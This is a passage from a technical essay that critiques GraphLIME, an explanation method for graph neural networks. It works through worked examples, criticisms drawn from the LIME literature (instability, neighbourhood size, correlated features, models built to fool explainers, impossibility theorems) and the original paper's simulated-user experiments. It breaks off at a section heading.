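In support, Liu and colleagues report that networks trained on only the top five features were about as accurate as networks trained on all of them. This is weak evidence, because other small sets of features did just as well. In Fulton County, Georgia, a network that used only the numbers of nearby facilities, such as grocery stores and restaurants, predicted obesity levels with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for a network that used every feature. For diabetes, visits to health facilities were among the top five features in two counties. Liu and colleagues find this intuitive because areas with more diabetes would have more such visits, but that would mean diabetes leads to the visits.

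In *Graph neural networks based log anomaly detection and explanation*, Li, Shi and van Leeuwen (2026) turn computer logs into graphs of events and use GraphLIME to find which features of an event matter to the network's internal description of it. They warn against reading their explanations as causes of a fault.

They also call GraphLIME a "local linear surrogate", whereas *Graph Reconstruction from Differentially Private GNN Explanations* (2026) calls the surrogate nonlinear, as Huang and colleagues do. Both descriptions have a basis, because HSIC Lasso is a linear regression of one similarity table on others, but the Gaussian kernel makes each table a nonlinear function of the feature's values. That nonlinearity disappears for Cora's 0/1 words. "Linear" is still misleading if it suggests that GraphLIME's scores estimate how much the probability falls when someone deletes a word, as LIME's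 coefficients do.

### Association and influence

GraphLIME never alters a word to see how the prediction changes, so it can't distinguish the words the network uses from words that merely occur in the same papers.

Take six papers with links 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 3–5, 4–5 and 5–6. Suppose the network ignores a paper's own words and labels the paper "Genetic Algorithms" whenever at least one linked paper contains "mutation". The target is paper 3, and all six papers lie within two hops of it. With $\rho = 0.1$, GraphLIME produces these scores:

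| | Papers 1–6 | NHSIC with predictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 1 1 1 0 1 0 | | |
| "mutation" | 1 1 0 0 0 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "population" | 1 1 1 0 1 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

GraphLIME selects "population" and gives "mutation" a score of zero. But the network gives "population" no weight, so deleting it from all six papers would change nothing, while deleting "mutation" from paper 2 would change paper 3's label.

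GraphLIME leaves out "mutation" because it pairs each paper's own words with that paper's own prediction. Huang and colleagues write the network as $f: \mathbb{R}^d \to \mathbb{R}$, a function of one node's d features, although a graph network's prediction also depends on the neighbours' features. This mismatch matters most where linked nodes differ, and less where homophily is strong, because linked papers then use similar words and a paper's own words can stand in for its neighbours'. LIME would also miss "mutation", because it would alter only paper 3's own words, but it would correctly give "population" a coefficient of zero.

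A second network might label a paper "Genetic Algorithms" whenever the paper itself contains "population". This network makes the same six predictions, so GraphLIME returns the same scores, and this time the scores are right. Changing the kernel or penalty could not distinguish the two networks, because the only information GraphLIME uses about a network is the predictions it collects. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, state a related limit for every explainer that uses only inputs and outputs. A developer can build a model that behaves fairly on the inputs an auditor submits and unfairly on real cases, and the explanations will not reveal the difference. GraphLIME can fail to distinguish two networks even without such deception, if their predictions agree on the nodes it collected.

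A larger sample would not solve the problem. *Feature Selection via L1-Penalized Squared-Loss Mutual Information* (Jitkrittum, Hachiya and Sugiyama, 2012) tests several selection methods on artificial data whose output is 1 if $X_1$ and $X_2$ are both 1, or if $X_3$ and $X_4$ are both 1. Three other features are copies of the output with 20% of the values flipped. The paper does not test HSIC Lasso, but the rule for a single coefficient gives its scores on this data. With unlimited data and $\rho = 0.1$, each noisy copy scores 0.20 and each of the four real inputs scores 0.01. If the output came from a trained network that used only those four inputs, the three highest-scoring features would be ones it never used.

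The main argument for GraphLIME's approach is that it uses real nodes, which are realistic inputs. *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology*, a review of explanation methods for research on drugs with several targets, warns that deleting random links from a biomedical graph for LIME can create cases that make no biological sense. Li and colleagues add that removing a node changes the messages that other nodes receive, so it is hard to trace a change in the output to one component. GraphLIME avoids both problems, but it does not show what the network would do if a feature changed. Toyokuni and Yamada's node-selecting version applies HSIC Lasso to perturbed copies of the target graph. HSIC Lasso can therefore work with data from interventions, and GraphLIME's limitation comes from the sample it uses.

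### One explanation for a whole neighbourhood

Suppose 20 papers all cite one survey article and have no other links. With N = 2, the setting that Huang and colleagues used, all 21 papers have the same neighbourhood, because any two citing papers are two links apart through the survey. GraphLIME then builds the same feature tables for all 21 targets.

Whether the explanations are also identical depends on which predictions GraphLIME uses. Huang and colleagues define $y_i$ as the probability of one class, but they write the output kernel with a vector norm, which would also suit the full row of class probabilities. With full rows, all 21 papers get the same scores, even if the network labels one "Genetic Algorithms" and another "Theory". With a single class, two papers get the same scores whenever they share a predicted label. It doesn't matter in either case which words the target contains.

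This happens because GraphLIME gives every collected node the same weight. With 21 nodes, the target's row and column make up 41 of the 441 entries in each table, or 9%. With 500 nodes, they make up 0.4%. LIME's distance weights would break the tie, and a version of GraphLIME could weight pairs of nodes by their distance from the target.

Neighbourhoods that merely overlap give similar explanations for the same reason, and large ones overlap heavily. Liu and colleagues set N to the number of layers in their network, and tried 5, 10 and 15 hidden layers. On a square grid where each tract touches four others, a neighbourhood of five hops contains 61 tracts and one of fifteen hops contains 481. Wayne County has 601 tracts, so at fifteen hops an explanation for one tract describes most of the county.

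Using the neighbours' predictions makes sense because one node with one prediction has no variation, so it can't show how features and predictions are related. Huang and colleagues argue that the neighbours' predictions capture more local information than the target's label alone. According to *Graph Reconstruction from Differentially Private GNN Explanations*, combining all the nodes averages out noise specific to individual nodes. Both arguments are strongest when the network treats the whole neighbourhood in much the same way. If it treats the target differently, averaging removes the information about the target that a reader wants.

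### Constant features and nearly constant predictions

A word that occurs in every collected paper gets a score of zero, as word D did in the earlier example, even if it is the most important word. Suppose the network labels a paper "Genetic Algorithms" whenever it contains "genetic", and the target and all the papers collected around it contain that word. GraphLIME then cannot select "genetic", even though it is the only reason for the label.

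The predictions in this cluster are also constant, so centring turns their table into zeros and leaves no variation to explain. Linked papers tend to share a label (homophily), which makes such neighbourhoods more common. A larger N may bring in papers that lack the word or have a different label, but it also makes the explanation less local.

When predictions are only nearly constant, a feature can still get a high score. Suppose the network gives three papers a probability of 0.999 and three others 0.998, and a word occurs only in the first three. After normalisation, the table of predictions is the same as it would be for probabilities of 1 and 0. The word's NHSIC is 1 and its score is 0.9, although the predictions differ by only 0.001. A score therefore doesn't measure the size of an effect, even when there is one. Combining scores across a county, as Liu and colleagues did, can give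 tracts where nearby predictions barely differ as much influence on the ranking as tracts where they differ widely.

Huang and colleagues offer GraphLIME as an explanation of the target's own prediction, but it excludes constant features, and a word that every paper in the neighbourhood contains can be the right explanation. LIME could find a shared word such as "genetic", because deleting it from copies of the target would change the prediction, provided that the network uses the target's own words. Excluding constant features could be defended if the reader wanted to know why the network treats some papers in the neighbourhood differently from others, since a word they all contain cannot explain the difference.

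### Interactions and weaker features

GraphLIME can fail to select either of two words when the prediction depends on whether a paper contains exactly one of them, as in the earlier example with "mutation" and "fitness".

Jitkrittum and colleagues tested other selection methods on this pattern, known as exclusive or. Their data had two relevant features and eight irrelevant ones, with 400 samples in each of 50 trials. They scored each method by F-measure, which is 1 when a method selects exactly the right features. The greedy method mRMR scored 0.28, and ordinary Lasso scored 0.26. Both methods share a weakness with HSIC Lasso, which is that they judge features one at a time or in pairs.

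HSIC itself can find the two features. In the same test, a method that computed one HSIC from all the weighted features together scored 1.00. Its optimization problem is not convex, so Jitkrittum and colleagues restarted the search 20 times from random points. HSIC Lasso is convex because it gives each feature a separate table, and this convexity guarantees the best possible fit to the collected data. On the earlier data with noisy copies, the joint method scored only 0.25, so a joint kernel alone doesn't solve the problem of association either.

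*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) instead uses a suitable kernel to split HSIC into contributions from single inputs and from groups of inputs. The method hides each patch of an image independently with probability one half. Words in real papers do not each occur independently with probability one half, so this split does not carry over directly to GraphLIME's data. Adding a table for every pair of words would be more direct, but Cora's 1,433 words form 1,026,028 pairs.

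GraphLIME can also drop a feature that is informative on its own. Liu and Ruan (2024), in *On the Limitation of Kernel Dependence Maximization for Feature Selection*, prove that the set of features with the highest joint HSIC can leave out a feature needed to explain the output. They state that their counterexamples do not extend to HSIC Lasso. But the Lasso penalty can have a similar effect on the kind of data they use. Suppose half of the papers are on genetic algorithms. One word occurs in 95% of those papers and 5% of the others, and a second word occurs in 70% and 30%. Within each group of papers, the two words occur independently of each other. Both words help to identify the topic. The second word's NHSIC with the topic is 0.16, which is above a penalty of 0.1, but after the deduction for overlap its score is

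$$[\,0.16 - 0.71 \times 0.13 - 0.1\,]_+ = 0$$

where 0.71 is the first word's score and 0.13 is the NHSIC between the two words. Without a penalty, both words would have positive scores.

### Evidence for or against a class

Unlike LIME's coefficients, GraphLIME's scores are never negative, and a word with a positive score can count for or against the class. In the earlier example, word A occurred in exactly the three papers that the network labelled "Genetic Algorithms". A word that occurred in exactly the other three would have the same table and the same NHSIC of 1. GraphLIME could select that word to explain the label of a paper that does not contain it.

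GraphLIME also discards the direction of the predictions. The output kernel uses only the size of the difference between two probabilities, which stays the same when each probability p is replaced by 1 − p. GraphLIME therefore gives the same scores whether it is explaining the predicted probability that a paper is on genetic algorithms or the probability that it is not.

Liu and colleagues call the missing sign the most relevant limitation of their study. Their ranking for Wayne County includes the number of restaurants but doesn't show whether tracts with more restaurants have more or less obesity. They also note that GraphLIME doesn't identify important interactions between features.

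For a 0/1 feature, a user can compare the average prediction for nodes with and without the feature in the collected data. The sign of the difference gives only the direction of the association in the neighbourhood. A U-shaped relation, which the kernel is meant to detect, has no single sign.

### Ties in small neighbourhoods

In n papers, 0/1 words can have at most $2^{n-1} - 1$ distinct tables, which gives the limit of 31 for six papers and only 15 for five. If 100 words vary within a neighbourhood of five papers, at least 85 of them must share a table with another word.

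The words most specific to the target are especially likely to tie. Suppose the target is the only one of the five papers that the network labels "Genetic Algorithms", and it contains eight words that the other four lack. All eight have the same pattern across the papers, so the data provide no basis for choosing among them, although the network may rely on only one. Users could at least see the problem if the software reported groups of tied words instead of picking from them.

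Features with many possible values rarely tie exactly, but a small neighbourhood still limits how many need positive scores. A centred table for n nodes has only n(n − 1)/2 entries that can vary freely, so with six nodes there is always an optimal solution with at most 15 positive scores, however many features the network uses. This limit can matter in practice, because the log graphs in Li and colleagues' study average between 6 and 34 nodes, depending on the dataset.

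### No surrogate that makes predictions

Huang and colleagues describe their explanation as a simple model g that approximates the network f, as LIME's surrogate approximates a classifier. But HSIC Lasso gives no prediction for any single node, so nobody can check the explanation with LIME's measure of local faithfulness, which compares the surrogate's outputs with the classifier's.

Making predictions from the selected features requires a second model. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues used an additional linear model to decide whether a prediction changed after they removed certain features. Yamada and colleagues had similarly trained a separate classifier in 2012 on the features that HSIC Lasso selected. Any measure of fit obtained this way depends on both the second model and the selected features, so a poor result could mean that GraphLIME selected the wrong features or that the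 second model used them badly.

GraphLIME produces one measure of fit, the squared difference between the table of predictions and the weighted sum of feature tables. In the example with "mutation" and "population", this difference is only 0.01, compared with 1 when nothing is selected, even though the selected word has no influence on the network. A small difference therefore shows only that the features account for the pattern of predictions in the neighbourhood.

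A more direct check is to delete a selected word and run the network again. The word has to be deleted from the neighbours as well as the target, because the network may use it there. Deleting a word can produce an unrealistic paper, a problem GraphLIME avoids by using real nodes. But in the six-paper example, one run without "population" would leave every label unchanged, which would show that selecting the word was a mistake.

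## Criticisms of LIME and which of them reach GraphLIME

Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, sort nearly fifty variants of LIME by the problem each is meant to fix. Some aim for explanations that are more local or match the model better, and others for steadier results, more readable output or faster computation. The survey lists GraphLIME only under readable output, because it adapts LIME to a new kind of data. It also describes GraphLIME as using nodes as features, although GraphLIME scores the features of nodes. But GraphLIME also replaced LIME's samples and surrogate, which are the targets of most criticism of LIME. The critics did not test GraphLIME, so we can only deduce from its formula what their results imply for it.

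### Repeated runs

LIME draws its altered copies at random, so two runs on the same input can give different coefficients. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measured this on census records with a random forest, a classifier that averages many decision trees. For each of 250 people, Burger fitted LIME's linear surrogate to two random draws of 1,500 records from the same pool of 150 similar people. The feature with the largest coefficient changed in 8% of cases. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) repeated each LIME explanation ten times on energy data and found that the explanations were very consistent for fault detection, but less so for energy use when a building was near the boundary between two building types.

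The usual reply to the criticism that LIME's explanations vary between runs is to draw more samples. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) proves that, for tables of numbers and a linear model, LIME's coefficients approach fixed values as the number of samples n grows. The error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as many samples halve it. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives the fixed values for text. More computing time can therefore mostly resolve the variation between runs, but it is harder to establish whether the fixed values are the right ones.

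GraphLIME draws no random samples, so the criticism that LIME's explanations vary between runs largely doesn't apply, except to the random orderings in the block version of the software. Drawing more samples isn't an option either, because the neighbourhood contains a fixed number of papers. Papers in Cora have about four neighbours on average, so a typical one-hop neighbourhood has about five papers, including the one being explained. GraphLIME returns the same list of features from those five papers every time, but the list is based on very little data. A user could test how much it depends on any single paper by leaving out one at a time and running GraphLIME again.

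### Small changes to the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, studied a different kind of instability, in which two very similar inputs get different explanations. They measured it by

$$\hat L(x) = \max_{x' \text{ near } x} \frac{\lVert E(x) - E(x')\rVert_2}{\lVert x - x'\rVert_2}$$

where $E(x)$ is the list of coefficients for input x. They trained random forests on several standard datasets, picked 200 test inputs from each, and searched around each input for the $x'$ that made this ratio largest. In data on Boston house prices, they found almost identical inputs with considerably different explanations. They also added slight noise to images of handwritten digits. The classifier's probabilities barely changed, but the explanations did, and LIME's were the most affected. Some of the measured difference may be sampling noise, since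 LIME also varies between runs on a single input.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola themselves ask whether an explanation should be more stable than the model it explains. Someone debugging a network that relies on background noise would want the explanation to include that noise, but someone who wants to learn about the subject matter would not. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) gives a more technical reply, proving a limit on how much the explanation can change in C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous inputs. When the input moves by some distance, the explanation changes by at most that distance times $\nabla f_{\max}/(2\sigma)$, where $\nabla f_{\max}$ is the model's steepest slope and σ is the width of the noise that generates the samples. Doubling σ halves the limit but makes the explanation less local.

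This criticism applies to GraphLIME mainly when links change. Changing a word in the target paper usually matters little, because the target is only one of the collected nodes, but changing a link can matter a great deal. Suppose a paper has 20 papers in its two-hop neighbourhood, counting itself, and it adds a citation to a survey that 200 other papers cite. The neighbourhood grows to 221 papers, and 91% of the data are new. The network's prediction may hardly change, because a graph convolutional network gives a heavily cited neighbour little weight. If the target now has four neighbours, the survey's words enter the first layer with a weight of $1/\sqrt{5 \times 202}$, or 0.03.

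### The size of the neighbourhood

The width of LIME's distance weights (the kernel width) can determine which features appear in the explanation. Garreau and von Luxburg show this with the model $f(x) = 10x_1 - 10x_2$ and eight further features that have no effect. For tables, LIME divides each feature's values into four ranges and records only whether a copy falls in the same range as the original. With a width of 1, the coefficients are about 11.4 for $x_1$, −4.1 for $x_2$, and zero for the rest. With a width of 0.53, the coefficient of $x_2$ is also zero, even though the model depends on $x_2$, because the weighted average of $x_2$ is the same inside the original's range as outside it.

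The problem also occurs with real data. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, trained a random forest on credit data for 1,000 German applicants with 20 features each. When they halved the kernel width given by a standard rule, 20% of the coefficients changed sign, so a feature that counted in an applicant's favour at one width could count against the same applicant at the other.

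Some variants of LIME choose the width automatically. OptiLIME, for example, does so by balancing stability against fit. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) instead drops the assumption that one level of locality is right. It proposes varying the level and reporting a surrogate's coverage, roughly the range of inputs it describes well. This seems the better response, because an automatic rule hides the choice of width from the reader without making other widths wrong.

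GraphLIME uses its hop count N, instead of a distance kernel, to set how local an explanation is. Suppose the target paper has three neighbours, and eight more papers are two links away. The network classifies six of these twelve papers, counting the target, as "Genetic Algorithms" with full confidence, and $\rho$ is 0.1.

| | Target and neighbours | Papers two links away | Score, N = 1 | Score, N = 2 |
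|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 1 1 0 0 | 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 | | |
| "mutation" | 1 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0.9 | 0.06 |
| "chromosome" | 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0.39 |

GraphLIME selects "mutation" with one hop, but with two hops its top word is "chromosome", which appears neither in the target nor in any of its neighbours.

Setting N to the network's number of layers, as Yuan and colleagues suggest, is less arbitrary than most choices of kernel width. But GraphLIME uses the collected papers as extra examples of how features relate to predictions, and the number of layers does not determine how far away those examples should be. With two layers, the prediction for a paper two links away depends on papers up to four links from the target. N is also coarse, with no setting between one and two hops. The 2021 proposal is easy to apply to GraphLIME, because a user can run it at several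 values of N and report which words persist.

### Unrealistic samples and correlated features

LIME usually changes features independently, which can produce inputs that would never occur. Burger tested this on five numerical features from the census records. Adding independent random noise to real people's values produced impossible records 72.9% of the time, mostly with negative capital gains or losses. The rate is high because noise is equally likely to raise or lower a value of zero, so someone with no gains and no losses gets at least one negative value in 75% of samples. Noise that preserved the correlations between features did no better, at 73.2%. Resampling real records from the 150 most similar people produced no impossible values.

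LIME's own sampler did much better on a different set of six features, where only 0.2% of its records were impossible. However, a detector of unusual records flagged 35.9% of its samples, compared with 10.1% of the real records Burger had set aside. Surrogates fitted to LIME's samples also matched the forest less well on real people similar to the target than surrogates fitted to resampled real records did, with a mean squared error of 0.0172 against 0.0064. The two kinds of surrogate had different top features in 90% of cases. The comparison favours real records somewhat, because Burger also used real records to measure the error. The two sets of samples differed in spread as well as realism, so realism may not explain the whole gap.

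These results are the best indirect evidence in favor of GraphLIME's use of real nodes, and the criticism does not apply to GraphLIME. The comparison is limited because Burger chose people with similar features, whereas GraphLIME chooses papers by their links, and linked papers can have quite different words.

Using real nodes makes correlated features harder to tell apart. Suppose that four of ten papers contain both "genetic" and "algorithm", one contains only "genetic", and five contain neither. The network predicts "Genetic Algorithms" for the four papers with both words and for none of the five with neither. If it also predicts that class for the paper with only "genetic", then "genetic" scores 0.9 and "algorithm" scores 0. If it doesn't, the scores are reversed. Which word gets the nonzero score therefore depends on the prediction for a single paper, and a neighbour's words could have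 changed that prediction.

When a target paper contains both words, LIME can delete one at a time and compare the results. A critic could object that few of the network's training papers contain only one of the words, so its response to such a paper may mean little. Burger accepts unusual samples for studying hypothetical changes, and objects only when they are used without disclosure to explain plausible cases. LIME's samples are more useful for finding out which word the network responds to, even though they are unrealistic.

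A good fit does not show which of several correlated features matters. Burger shuffled the columns of the resampled records, which broke the correlations but kept each feature's values. The error stayed almost the same, at 0.0066, but the top feature changed in 20.4% of cases, compared with 8% from sampling alone.

### Models built to deceive

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built the kind of classifier Popoola and Sheppard warn about, which applies a biased rule to real inputs and a harmless one to inputs that look altered. (SHAP, another popular method, divides a prediction among the features.) One of their test cases was COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. *SHLIME* (2025) looks for a defence against such classifiers. More realistic samples are a natural countermeasure, because they are harder for the classifier to distinguish from real inputs.

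This attack fails against GraphLIME, which runs the network only on the unaltered graph. A different deception would work, and it follows from the rule for a single coefficient. Suppose a developer includes a feature that the network ignores and fills it with each node's prediction. With equal kernel widths, the planted feature has an NHSIC of 1 with the predictions, so its score is 0.9 when $\rho$ is 0.1. Any other feature with NHSIC s then scores

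$$[\,s - 0.9s - 0.1\,]_+ = [\,0.1(s - 1)\,]_+ = 0$$

because s is never more than 1. One unused column can thus remove every other feature from the explanation, including the one the developer wants to hide. An auditor could catch the trick by deleting the column, and it would not work against LIME.

### Global patterns in a local surrogate

For tabular data, LIME draws its samples from the whole range of the data and relies on distance weights to keep the surrogate local. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, argue that the weights are not enough. They trained a random forest on 1,000 points arranged in two interlocking half-moons and used LIME to explain its predictions at three points in different places. The three surrogates had boundaries with similar slopes, although the forest's boundary ran in a different direction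 near each point. LIME had apparently learned the overall shape of the data.

Laugel and colleagues then measured how well each surrogate agreed with the classifier on points very close to the target, using AUC, a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They compared ordinary LIME with a version that used a narrower kernel and with their own method, which finds the nearest point where the prediction changes and samples around it.

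| Dataset | LIME | LIME, narrower kernel | Samples around the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

On the real datasets, the new samples made a large difference, but the narrower kernel made little. *ABLE* (2025) follows a similar idea and builds its local model from pairs of points on either side of the boundary.

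Burger's test on half-moons is even closer to GraphLIME's situation, because its surrogates used no distance weights. The targets were 50 points where a neural network was almost undecided. The surrogates' mean squared error was 0.109 near the targets and 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood. Only 4.3% of the test points were near a target, so the larger error there had little effect on the overall average. GraphLIME also gives every node equal weight, and in most two-hop neighbourhoods the majority of nodes are two links away.

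Amoukou and Brunel show that the problem occurs even when the features are independent. Their simplest model adds $X_1$ and $X_2$ when $X_6$ is negative or zero, and $X_3$ and $X_4$ when it is positive. For each input, they checked whether an explainer's top two features were the two that the model used. LIME was right 53% of the time, hardly better than the 50% for a global method that gives every input the same ranking.

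In a similar example with words, suppose the network bases its prediction on the presence of "mutation" in papers that contain "evolution", and on the presence of "neuron" in papers that do not. The neighbourhood has eight papers, one for each combination of the three words. "Mutation" and "neuron" each have an NHSIC of 0.25 with the predictions, so GraphLIME scores both 0.15, and it scores "evolution" 0. If the target contains all three words, "mutation" should rank above "neuron", but their scores are equal. LIME does somewhat better because it weights copies by their distance from the target. If each deleted word divides a copy's weight by four, LIME's coefficients are 0.8 for "mutation", 0.2 for "neuron" and 0 for "evolution".

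In GraphLIME's defence, an explanation shared by many inputs can still be good. Amoukou and Brunel's method, R-LOCO, sorts inputs into groups and gives each group a single explanation, based on how much worse predictions become without each feature. On the simple model, it was right 97% of the time. But R-LOCO groups inputs for which the same features matter, and when Amoukou and Brunel grouped inputs by similar feature values instead, accuracy fell to 89%. They also show that the error grows with the share of inputs in the wrong group. GraphLIME groups papers by their links, which works only to the extent that the network treats linked papers alike. If all the papers in the example contained "evolution", GraphLIME would give "mutation" 0.9 and "neuron" 0.

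Other researchers have also replaced LIME's linear surrogate, as GraphLIME did in 2020. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) combines samples from a small ball around the target with a surrogate made of joined line segments. It reports significantly lower error than LIME on every dataset and classifier tested, and attributes the improvement to both changes. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) uses a decision tree with smooth splits and also reports better fits, but requires more computation. Knab and colleagues advise caution about results for new LIME variants, because many papers compare them only with the original and about half release no code. Still, unlike GraphLIME, these surrogates make predictions that anyone can check near the target.

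### Impossibility results

Some criticisms take the form of theorems about whole classes of methods. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP. A method is complete if the features' scores $\Phi_j$ add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a set of reference inputs μ:

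$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\, f(X)$$

An attribution method is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for reasonably flexible models, including typical neural networks, such scores can be no better than random guessing at showing how the output responds to a change in a feature.

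For example, if a model has one feature and its output is 0 at the reference input and 1 at the target, completeness requires the feature's score to be 1. The score is the same whether the output is rising or falling at the target.

The theorem does not cover LIME, which Bilodeau and colleagues place in a separate group of local approximations. It does not cover GraphLIME either, whose scores do not add up to any difference in the network's output. The proof also assumes continuous features and would not extend to binary ones, like Cora's words. Bilodeau and colleagues also warn that a positive score does not establish the direction of a feature's effect, and that a score of zero does not establish that the feature is irrelevant. These warnings still apply to GraphLIME. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about the model, then running the model many times to find out.

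Theorems about correlated features are more relevant to GraphLIME. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear (one is nearly a multiple of another), no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. "Complete" here describes the ranking, not a sum. The proof relies on the fact that equally good models can differ in which of the features matters more. The ratio of credit between two such features depends on the type of model, and for Lasso it is infinite. HSIC Lasso uses the same penalty, and the example with "genetic" and "algorithm" shows the same all-or-nothing result. The theorem is about rankings in general, so it also limits LIME.

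*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related result for simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead of single ones. GraphLIME could do this by reporting "genetic" and "algorithm" as one entry. The reader would no longer learn which of the two words the network uses, but could not reliably learn that from the data from real papers anyway.

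| Criticism | Force against LIME | Force against GraphLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Runs differ | Moderate; more samples help | Very weak, but small neighbourhoods give little data |
| Similar inputs get different explanations | Strong, though the model may be unstable too | Weak for words, strong for links |
| Neighbourhood size decides the answer | Strong | Strong; hop count replaces kernel width |
| Samples are unrealistic | Strong when features depend on each other | None |
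| Correlated features are hard to separate | Moderate; LIME can change one at a time | Strong |
| Models can deceive the explainer | Strong | This attack fails, but a planted feature works |
| Surrogate follows global patterns | Strong | Strong where the network treats neighbours differently |
| Impossibility for complete and linear methods | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Impossibility under collinearity | Applies | Applies, with all-or-nothing scores |

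## The original experiments with simulated users

Huang and colleagues ran three experiments to test whether GraphLIME ignores useless features, helps a user decide which predictions to trust, and helps a user choose the better of two networks. They simulated the users with fixed rules. The experiments follow those in the 2016 LIME paper, but several changes to the design weaken the results.

All three experiments use Cora and Pubmed, with 80% of each dataset for training and 20% for testing. The networks are GraphSAGE, which combines each node's features with a summary of its neighbours' features, and the graph attention network (GAT). The experiments compare GraphLIME with LIME, GNNExplainer, a greedy procedure that removes the most influential features until the prediction changes, and a random choice of features.

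### Filtering out noise

Huang and colleagues added 10 random features to every node, trained a network to a test accuracy above 80%, and explained its predictions for 200 test nodes. They counted how many of the random features appeared in each explanation. GraphLIME and GNNExplainer selected almost none. LIME mostly selected between one and four, the random procedure selected about as many, and the greedy procedure selected slightly fewer. The unofficial PyTorch implementation reproduces this experiment, so the result does not depend on the original code.

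The paper doesn't state how many features each explanation contained, but the random procedure's result suggests the number was large. Cora has 1,443 features, including the noise features, so a random list of 10 contains 0.07 noise features on average. An average of two would require a list of about 290 features on Cora, or about 100 on Pubmed. Either the lists were far longer than anyone would read, or the random procedure did not draw evenly from all features.

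Long lists would also change what GraphLIME's result means. HSIC Lasso gives most features a score of zero. If GraphLIME returned only the features with positive scores while LIME and the random procedure filled their lists, GraphLIME would select fewer noise features just because it selected fewer features overall. If it filled its list too, the number of noise features in it could depend on how the software orders features tied at zero.

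The paper also does not describe how the noise was generated, which affects how hard it is to filter out. If the noise resembles Cora's real features, each of which equals 1 in about 1.3% of papers, a noise feature has a 77% chance of being 0 throughout a neighbourhood of 20 papers. GraphLIME cannot select such a feature because it is constant. If each noise value is instead a fair coin toss, nearly every noise feature varies. The squared correlation between a noise feature and the predictions then averages 0.05, and has roughly a one in six chance of exceeding a penalty of 0.1. About two of the ten noise features would pass that threshold, although the deduction for overlap could still remove them.

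A more basic problem is that the experiment assumes a network with good test accuracy ignores the noise. A network can classify 80% of papers correctly and still give a random feature some weight, because the feature can match the training labels by chance. A faithful explanation would then include that feature, and the experiment would count it as a mistake. *GraphSVX* (2021), which introduced a rival explainer and used GraphLIME as a baseline, states this assumption and offers some support for it. Adding 20% more features, all noise, left a graph convolutional network's test accuracy on Cora at 86%. In a parallel test with noise nodes instead of noise features, a GAT gave the noise nodes an average attention weight of 0.11, against 0.15 for real nodes. The difference is in the expected direction, but a network that ignored the noise nodes would give them almost no weight.

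Even if the network does ignore the noise, a method can pass this test without using the network. HSIC Lasso would filter out the noise equally well if it were run on the papers' true labels instead of the network's predictions, because the noise is unrelated to the labels too. The experiment therefore supports the claim that HSIC Lasso is good at rejecting features unrelated to the output it is given, which results on artificial data had already suggested in 2012. It can't show that the network uses the features GraphLIME selects. In the earlier six-paper example, "population" had no influence on the network but matched its predictions, and selecting it would count as a success in this test.

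Later versions of the test use more noise, which makes short lists informative. In *HiSE*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added 30% noise features to graphs with several types of node, so that a random list of 10 contains 2.3 noise features on average. GraphLIME did only slightly better than random. The comparison disadvantages GraphLIME, because it was designed for graphs with one type of node and received only one randomly chosen part of each graph. *GraphSVX* reports that the amount of noise, its distribution and the length of the lists all significantly affected the results, but did so consistently across explainers.

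### Trusting a prediction

The second experiment gives GraphLIME's best-known scores. It runs as follows.

1. Choose 30% of the features at random and mark them as untrustworthy. On Cora this is 430 words.
2. Train a network and record its predictions for the test nodes.
3. Remove the marked features and run the network again. A prediction that changes is untrustworthy, and one that stays the same is trustworthy.
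4. Give a simulated user an explanation of each original prediction, and apply a rule to decide whether the user trusts it.
5. Compare the user's decisions with the results of step 3.

Huang and colleagues repeated this 100 times and averaged the F1 score for the trustworthy predictions:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of trusted predictions that are trustworthy, and recall is the share of trustworthy predictions that the user trusts. With 10 features per explanation, the scores in per cent were:

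| Explainer | Cora, GraphSAGE | Cora, GAT | Pubmed, GraphSAGE | Pubmed, GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphLIME | 95.3 | 96.1 | 92.5 | 92.1 |
| LIME | 89.3 | 91.3 | 83.6 | 79.1 |
| GNNExplainer | 77.6 | 73.7 | 79.5 | 70.8 |
| Greedy | 71.7 | 72.9 | 63.5 | 55.8 |
| Random | 40.4 | 37.1 | 21.9 | 36.2 |

They also tried 15, 20 and 25 features. GraphLIME scored highest every time, between 91.2 and 96.2. Its lead over LIME ranged from 4.8 points, on Cora with GAT and 10 features, to 21.7 points, on Pubmed with GAT and 20 features.

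#### Two rules for the simulated user

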